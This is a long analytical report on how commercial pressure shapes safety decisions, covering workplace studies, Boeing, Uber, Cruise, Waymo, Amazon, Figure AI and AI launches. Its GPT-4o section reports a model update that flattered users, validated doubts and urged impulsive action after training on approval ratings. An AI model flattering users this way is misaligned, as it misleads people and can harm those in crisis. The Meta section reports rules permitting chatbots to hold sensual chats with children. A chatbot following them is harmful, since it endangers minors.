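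If short-term targets lead to accidents, taking a company off the stock market should reduce them, even if its new owners want profit just as much. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, tested this on 244 listed US companies taken over between 1997 and 2007 by private equity firms, which buy whole companies, usually with borrowed money, to sell them later. Compared with similar workplaces, injury rates fell by 11.1% to 15.0% between the four years before a buyout and the four years after. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies weren't merely reporting fewer injuries.

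Injuries fell less when the buyout added more debt, which matches what Cohn and Wardlaw had found in listed companies. They fell more in firms that analysts and fast-trading investors had watched closely, which suggests that relief from quarterly targets helped, though Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. Executives they interviewed credited closer monitoring and a focus on the core business. Companies whose injuries fell most were more likely to go public again, which is usually the most profitable way for the owners to sell.

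Averages can hide bad cases. In *Profit Over Safety* (2022), the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group, counted at least four amputations and three deaths that federal inspectors investigated at Packers Sanitation, a cleaning company for food plants, after the private equity firm Blackstone bought it in 2018. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found that coal mines became less safe under stock-market ownership, mainly where productivity rose most.

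These studies suggest asking how soon an AI company's owners expect their money back. A listed company would face quarterly forecasts, and a private one faces investors who compare growth before each funding round, so private ownership protects safety only if the owners can wait for returns. The buyout firms also had reason to care about injuries because a future buyer could look up the record. Buyers of an AI company would find no equivalent figure for the harm its models do.

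### Competition and misconduct

The models of AI races predict that competition lowers caution when the prize for being first is large. In ordinary markets, the best evidence suggests that competition makes firms more cautious. Chen, Su and colleagues, in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, followed 8,427 listed US firms from 2000 to 2018. They measured competitive threat by how closely the wording of a firm's product descriptions matched the changes its rivals were making to theirs. They measured misconduct with a database of federal penalties, in which workplace safety violations are the most common offence.

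Chen and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in competitive threat was associated with 31.5% lower penalties. They controlled for size and profitability, which matters because firms facing more competition tend to be smaller and younger. Misconduct also fell in industries where large cuts to import tariffs had exposed firms to foreign rivals. However, the researchers don't claim that these associations are causal.

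Their explanation is that misconduct hurts a firm more when its customers and staff can easily go elsewhere. After a violation, sales growth fell more at firms in competitive markets than at others, and breaches of employment rules did more harm to productivity and staff retention. This supports the argument that reputation makes safety profitable, although penalty data cover only the misconduct that federal agencies caught and punished.

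The result is weak evidence about frontier AI companies, which may gain a lasting lead by being first. They also have fewer binding rules to break, so a clean record would mean less. The result applies better to companies that sell similar chatbots or warehouse robots, whose customers can compare products and switch.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Ford Pinto

Statistics can show a correlation between profit pressure and injuries, but finding out what managers knew requires looking at individual cases. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both crashes, automatic flight software called MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

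The House of Representatives' transport committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the report's five main factors, which also include faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment". Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes Rick Larsen, chair of the aviation subcommittee, as saying that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms. He took the clocks as proof that the schedule mattered more than safety. The committee also described a contract that would have cost Boeing $1 million per aircraft sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots had needed simulator training for the new model.

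By the four questions set out earlier, this is a strong case. Boeing knew about MCAS and withheld information about it from regulators, airlines and pilots. It also had a documented financial reason to avoid the additional training that was available. But the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and although a countdown clock shows there was pressure, it doesn't show that anyone refused a particular safeguard because of it. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) attributes the crashes to engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", so mistakes mattered as well as incentives. The decisions were also unprofitable. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*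 (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that Boeing's own employees carried out some of the FAA's certification work. Most frontier AI companies also test their own models, usually without a regulator that could take them out of service.

The Ford Pinto is a weaker example than its fame suggests. The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged the popular account in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". WardsAuto reports that he found far fewer deaths from rear-end collision fires than the thousands popularly claimed. As noted earlier, the notorious cost-benefit memo wasn't about rear-end collisions.

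In 1980, Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described allegations that Ford had rushed to market the Pinto, a car weighing less than 2,000 pounds and costing less than $2,000, despite the results of its own prototype tests. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide that year, but in 1981 a California appeal court upheld a civil verdict against the company over a fatal Pinto fire. According to Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022), the courts recognised a pattern of callous disregard for public safety, although they reduced the punitive damages. The two outcomes are compatible because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil verdict.

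### The same pressure without shareholders

NASA has no shareholders, but it lost two space shuttles after managers under schedule pressure set aside engineers' concerns. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in cold weather because rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. The commission also criticised NASA's push to fly far more often than its staff and spare parts allowed.

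Columbia broke up in February 2003, again killing seven people, after a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the request. The investigators found that the programme was under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date, much like Boeing's clocks.

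A deadline can therefore push safety aside even without a profit motive. Politicians had promised a schedule, NASA's budget depended on their support, and the risk looked normal because past flights had survived similar damage. A government AI laboratory could face the same pressures. This supports David Robinson's view that an organisation's habits matter as well as its incentives.

Profit can still contribute to accidents. The mining study compared the same mines, with the same geology, as prices changed, and injuries rose when there was more money to be made. Political promises, like profit, can create pressure to avoid delays.

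The shuttle programme was also subject to commercial incentives. The Challenger commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

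## Robots and self-driving cars: safety decisions that were investigated

Investigators have examined two self-driving car crashes about as closely as Congress examined the Boeing 737 MAX. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a law firm collected more than 205,000 documents after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. The evidence about Waymo, Amazon's warehouses and the humanoid robot maker Figure AI is more limited or more disputed.

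### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo hit and killed her at 39 mph. Uber's self-driving software was in control, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what happened in the car:

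| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software expects to stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
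| 1.2 | It predicts a collision with a bicycle, and a one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The software had more than five seconds of sensor data but discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

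Uber had added the one-second block because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to notice the danger and take over, but the software didn't warn the operator when the block began. If braking at the car's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent a crash, the software didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact.

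The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with its own system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

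### Why the operator was alone

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to a single operator. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording easier.

The operator in Tempe looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

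Uber had reason to expect this kind of failure. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Research on automation consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, while its engineers were building software that didn't account for them.

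Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations also did the safety manager's job. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and traced them to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Naming the operator's distraction as the probable cause is close to what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system's failure, though this operator had broken a clear rule and the NTSB also faulted Uber.

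Judged by the four questions, Uber's removal of the second operator is the clearest example in this case. Uber knew that operators used their phones, had a safeguard, removed it and gave a reason. The reason was commercial in the broad sense that a larger test fleet would bring a product to market sooner. However, Uber wasn't selling rides in these cars and had stopped carrying passengers in them in November 2017. A manager might also have sincerely believed the tablet made the second person unnecessary.

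Commercial pressure is a weaker explanation for Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking, because Uber gave a technical reason for it. But Uber solved that technical problem after the crash. It stopped testing on public roads the next day, and by the time it resumed nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. It had also brought back the second operator, created a safety department and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. Uber could therefore have adopted these safeguards earlier by delaying its testing for some months.

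### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Smart Cities Dive, the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while pulling over at up to 7.7 mph, causing serious injuries.

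Cruise's software wrongly registered the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled out of traffic. This is often sensible after a minor collision, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still. Nobody has established that the company knew about this fault before the crash, so it looks like an engineering mistake.

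Cruise's statements to officials afterwards are better documented. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The report is based on interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. An engineer described the dragging in a company-wide chat channel at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, and more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials began. The dragging is described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting.

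Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging in their meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to play a 45-second video and answer any questions, but the internet connection was poor, the video probably froze or went blank, and nobody asked. The video played properly only in an afternoon meeting with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, where officials asked about the dragging. The DMV learned about it from another agency.

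Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it submitted to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing them, with little supervision from the company's lawyers. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Before it learned otherwise, Cruise's press team had drafted a statement saying the car stopped immediately after the impact. The team went on giving journalists inaccurate information into the afternoon.

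The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators, noting that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it didn't interview the regulators. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

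Ten months later, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under the deferred prosecution agreement described in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can pursue the charge if the company breaks the agreement within three years. The admission concerns the written report, while the law firm's most favourable evidence concerns the meetings and the video. The agreement is also not a court verdict, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. Even so, the admission weakens the claim that poor communication explains everything.

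### What Cruise was protecting

The law firm found that senior managers were fixated on correcting early news reports, which blamed Cruise for the crash without mentioning the Nissan. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege" and "drowning". According to the report, Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time. It had started charging for driverless rides in June 2022 and was considering cities from Nashville to Dubai. Fortune (2024) describes Cruise as part of GM's effort to become "a transportation company of the future".

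Fear of bad publicity is therefore a documented reason for what Cruise chose to emphasise. It is less certain that anyone left out the dragging to protect revenue. Whatever the motive, the DMV said the omission made it harder to judge whether Cruise's other cars were safe.

Cruise lost far more by this than it could have gained. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere, and in December it cut 24% of its workforce. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left. In addition to the criminal fine, Cruise received a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, according to KSFO, and it offered $75,000 to settle the California commission's case. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

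The two federal penalties came to $2 million, which GM could easily afford. Losing the permit mattered much more because it stopped the service. A company could reasonably treat candour as optional only if it expected nothing worse than the fines.

### What crash rates leave out

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla both publish figures to argue that their software is safer than human drivers. Waymo reports how often its cars crash with nobody at the wheel, and its own researchers have compared that rate with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Tesla reports how far its cars travel between collisions when its driver-assistance software is on and a human is supposed to be watching the road.

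Waymo's figures cover its software driving alone, while Tesla's cover its software and a human driver together, in conditions where the driver has chosen to switch the software on. A driver who takes over in heavy rain removes difficult miles from Tesla's total, and one who brakes in time prevents a crash that the software would have caused. Comparing Tesla's figures with an American average also mixes the effect of the software with that of newer cars. Tesla's figures therefore can't show how safe its cars would be without drivers. A jury has held the company partly responsible for a fatal crash in which its software was on.

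Waymo's comparison is more informative, but it depends on the crash rate estimated for human drivers. Drivers often don't report scrapes, so researchers must estimate the missing crashes, and a high estimate makes the robotaxis look safer. The comparison is more reliable for serious-injury crashes, because police record most of them. Waymo's researchers work for the company that benefits from a favorable result, but outsiders can check their calculations where Waymo publishes the data.

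Deaths are too rare for a small fleet to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Cruise said the October crash was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. American roads have roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would cause about 0.06 deaths over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than the human average.

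A list of collisions can also hide a serious hazard. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. That list gave little sign that the car couldn't recognise a person crossing the road. Counting every crash can also overstate the danger. A raw count would include both Waymos involved in a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, when a speeding car hit one that had stopped at an intersection and pushed it into the other. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026).

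### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's most serious documented safety problem in 2025 and 2026 was that its cars failed to stop properly for school buses, which would hardly show up in a crash rate. Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Austin's school district recorded 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke this rule, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

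NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis running school bus stop signs in October 2025. Waymo said it had updated the software in all affected cars by November, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA has counted happened after the update, so in November 2026 the agency opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

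Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, describes a Waymo recall in June 2026 over a fault that let cars enter roads closed for construction. In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into closed sections. In January, a Waymo hit a child who had stepped out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked sharply and the child's injuries were minor, so this crash alone is weak evidence that Waymo was careless.

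The school bus violations are a better test of how Waymo handles trade-offs. By the autumn of 2025, Waymo knew about them, and Austin's school district had asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. This safeguard didn't depend on new software, but it would have cost Waymo the fares from those hours. A company could refuse such a request because it wanted to protect its revenue, or because it sincerely expected the software update to work and thought its cars were safer than the human drivers who would replace them. The investigations concern whether the update worked, so a commercial motive is only an inference.

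### Whether only rich companies can afford caution

Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, while Waymo is still carrying passengers. This seems to support the view that safety is good for business, but Alphabet's other businesses earn enough to fund years of testing, so Waymo may be careful because it can afford to be. The studies of injuries at companies short of cash suggest that a company's finances affect safety.

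Financial backing was not enough to ensure safety at Cruise. GM owned about 79% of the company, which laid off nearly a quarter of its staff only after the crash. In its annual report for 2022, GM promised to deliver self-driving services "as soon as possible" while keeping safety as the condition for expansion, leaving managers to decide what to do when the two conflicted. Uber's self-driving division was also well funded, with more than 1,000 employees and 40 test cars in Tempe, but it had no safety department.

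State rules also influenced companies. California could take away a company's permit, and did so within weeks when it lost confidence in Cruise. When Uber began work in Arizona, the state let companies test without applying for permission, but its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. In both states, the company lost access to the roads after a serious failure, but only California's permit gave officials a routine way to demand information beforehand. A company that needs a permit to earn money has a commercial reason to satisfy its regulator, even if its passengers can't judge how well its cars drive.

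Waymo could also have afforded to keep its cars away from schools for a few hours a day, though the cost could have badly hurt a small rival. If a company declines a safeguard it can afford, lack of money can't be the reason.

### Amazon's warehouse studies

Warehouse robots can make work more dangerous even when they don't hit anyone. In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers who stand at a station and pick out items. The workers walk much less, but they can spend more of the shift reaching, bending and lifting.

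In December 2024, the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee published a report on Amazon after an 18-month investigation led by its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The report relies on two internal studies that Amazon began after injuries surged in 2019 (*Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says*, Insurance Journal, 2024).

The earlier study, Project Soteria, looked for the causes of injuries in 2020 and proposed a slower pace of work, among other changes. The Senate HELP Committee calls it Amazon's first causal analysis of warehouse injuries and says the company declined to adopt its recommendations. Project Elderwand followed in 2021. According to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, it estimated that workers who pick items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about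 one every 19 seconds, before their risk of a lower-back injury rose. Workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded this number.

The committee found that the possible effect on "customer experience" was why Amazon never set a limit. One of the project team's criteria for the success of a small pilot was whether it harmed customers' experience, according to documents described in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. This is some of the most direct evidence of a commercial consideration in these cases because it comes from the company's own documents about a particular safeguard.

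Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions. It told the committee that it had dropped the change for "technical reasons" to do with the proposed software, and said publicly that the Elderwand pilot had shown the change to be "ineffective". If the pilot did fail, Amazon had a good reason not to adopt that version, but not necessarily to leave the number of movements unlimited, because the failure of a software tool doesn't show that workers can safely exceed the limit.

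Amazon's reply about Soteria is harder to assess. The company called the study "analytically unsound", Common Dreams reports, and the committee found that a second Amazon team had suggested workers' "frailty" caused the injuries. A firm should be able to check its own research and reject a bad study. But frailty and work pace can both contribute to injuries. Weaker workers may get hurt more often at any given pace, and a slower pace may still reduce injuries for everyone.

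The committee also reported that Amazon recorded 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024). Amazon replied that it compares itself with similar employers. That is reasonable if its warehouses do heavier or faster work than most, but the comparison can't show that the pace is safe, since similar employers may all work too fast. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, dismissed the report as a partisan attack full of "innuendo, hearsay, and misrepresentations". The committee was led by a long-standing critic of Amazon and may well have chosen the most damaging documents, but Amazon's reply disputed what its studies proved without denying that they existed.

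### Gruendel's complaint against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI, filed on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California, is the best-known dispute over the safety of humanoid robots. Nearly everything in it remains an allegation. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures when he arrived as head of product safety, and that it rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

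Gruendel says he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to Thubron, Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Nobody was hurt. Such faults matter more as the number of robots grows, and Figure has forecast that more than 200,000 of its robots will be working in factories and homes by 2029. If one in a hundred malfunctioned this way each year, there would be more than 2,000 such malfunctions, some of them in homes with people present.

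Gruendel's allegation about a safety plan is the most relevant to commercial incentives. He says that the company asked him to prepare the plan for a presentation to two possible investors, and that he warned executives not to weaken it afterwards. He alleges that they "gutted" it in the same month that the investment round closed, which could have misled the investors. If he is right, the plan had commercial value only until the money arrived, because investors couldn't easily check whether the company kept to it.

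Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court. Gruendel is seeking damages, and his lawyer's description of a "rush to market" is an argument made for a client. Dated versions of the safety plan would help settle the dispute, as would performance reviews written before he complained. He has asked for a jury trial, but federal civil cases often take years to reach trial.

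### Where the motive is on record

The next table applies the four questions to each case. It separates the Cruise crash from the company's account of it, because the evidence for the two is so different.

| Case | Did the firm know of the risk? | Was a safeguard available? | Did the firm drop or delay it? | Is a commercial reason on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, second operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: Uber wanted to run more test cars |
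| Uber, Volvo's braking | It knew the braking was off | Yes, after technical work | Yes | No: Uber gave a technical reason |
| Cruise, the dragging | Not established | A later update fixed the fault | Not established | No |
| Cruise, reports to officials | Yes | Yes, a full account | Yes | Partly: managers feared bad publicity |
| Waymo, school buses | Yes, by autumn 2025 | Yes, at least during school travel | Under investigation | No, only inferred |
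| Amazon, limit on movements | Yes, according to the committee | Disputed by Amazon | Yes | Yes, according to the committee; Amazon denies it |
| Figure AI, safety plan | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged and denied | Alleged and denied |

No company in the table left a written statement that it chose money over safety. Uber talked about the number of test cars, Cruise's managers about headlines, and Amazon's staff about customers' experience. Managers usually describe commercial pressure in terms of their own jobs, so searching for an explicit choice of profit over safety would miss most real cases. But almost any business decision affects costs or customers, and treating every such effect as a motive would make the accusation impossible to disprove. The evidence is strongest where someone named a particular safeguard and what the company would lose by keeping it, as someone appears to have done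 in the Elderwand documents.

Most of the safeguards in these cases were backups. Uber's second operator could have warned the first, and Volvo's automatic braking could have made up for failures in Uber's software. A backup looks wasteful while the main system works, so it is easy to cut when a company wants to move faster. The engineers and managers who cut it may sincerely believe the remaining protection is enough. Uber relied on its operator to compensate for its software's limits while making the operator's job harder.

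Whether a company's reasons for a safety decision become public depends on who has the power to ask for them. Uber told federal investigators looking into a death why it had switched to a single operator per car. When Uber made the change in 2017, Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test their cars or to explain how many people would be in them.

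## AI products launched despite warnings

Regulators rarely investigate chatbot launches the way the NTSB investigates crashes, so most of what the public knows about the four launches below comes from leaked documents, court filings, former employees and an unusually detailed post-mortem by OpenAI. The products are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's AI characters, the image editor in xAI's Grok and Character.AI's companion chatbots. The warnings ranged from testers' vague unease to a written objection from a head of child safety policy.

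### GPT-4o: one week of tests, then a flattering update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in about a week to meet the launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

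Nobody has shown that a longer test would have found a danger that the short one missed. In a safety report published nearly three months after the launch, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its policy allowed release. The commercial motive is also uncertain. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege in a lawsuit that Sam Altman brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google, but the closeness of the two dates doesn't prove this.

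A better-documented failure came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The 2024 tests weren't designed to catch this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

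OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more of those that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

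Before release, the GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared a small group of users' reactions to the new version with other users' reactions to the old one. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test.

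OpenAI then weighed its testers' unease against the favourable data and launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision to launch or whether anyone was harmed in those few days.

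By the four questions, the evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger is weak, because the testers' feeling that something was off didn't identify a hazard. But OpenAI did have a safeguard, since it could have held the update back while it worked out what the testers had noticed. OpenAI released five major updates in a year, so delaying one by a few weeks would probably have done it little harm. The commercial reason is only partly on record, because OpenAI cites users' approval and doesn't mention revenue.

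### Why a test built on user ratings favours the harmful version

Suppose a company shows 10,000 people answers from two versions of a chatbot, and 53% prefer the one that flatters them. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than one percentage point, so the company can be confident within days that users prefer the flattering version. Suppose that version also does serious harm to one user in 100,000 each month, for example by encouraging someone in a mental health crisis to stop treatment. A one-week test with 10,000 users would have about a 98% chance of finding no such cases. After release to 500 million people, the same rate would mean 5,000 cases a month.

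Even those cases would be hard to recognise. The harm may come weeks after the conversation, the family may never read the chat, and some of the people harmed would have had a crisis anyway. The company sees engagement data every morning but learns about harm from a journalist or a lawyer, often more than a year later.

User approval influenced both the training of the GPT-4o update and the decision to release it. OpenAI used thumbs-up data in training, and its A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such tests, so they were poorly suited to revealing this flaw. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

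Staff who cared only about users could read high ratings as a sign that the product was helping people. High ratings also predict growth, so a manager who wants to launch has little reason to question them.

The remedy is to test for flattery rather than wait for injuries. Injuries from flattery may be rare, but flattery is common, and a few hundred test questions can show whether a model agrees with users who are plainly wrong. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered malicious use, and OpenAI had mainly used measures of the model's own misbehaviour to track progress.

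### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Staff at Meta put their concerns about its AI characters in writing. These are chatbots that people talk to for companionship or entertainment, and Meta released them on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters reported in January 2026 on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, and wrote that this was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that such characters sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the product.

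The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg overruled staff who wanted stricter limits. According to a February 2024 meeting summary, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, but managers had refused and said this was Zuckerberg's decision.

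These documents are colleagues' accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and the filing contains no message that he wrote. Some of the evidence is in his favour. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from having romantic chats with underage characters. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and the state did choose which documents to quote.

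The chatbot rules that Meta's staff and contractors followed became public in August 2025. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and gave sample lines for such role play. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which reprints the Reuters investigation, the document recorded approval from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. The chief ethicist's approval means that ethics was not brought in late, but it doesn't show that the ethicist read every example.

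Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its policies. The document prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed chatbots to praise a child's attractiveness in other terms. A single bad example could easily slip through, but that distinction is hard to explain unless somebody had thought about where to draw the line.

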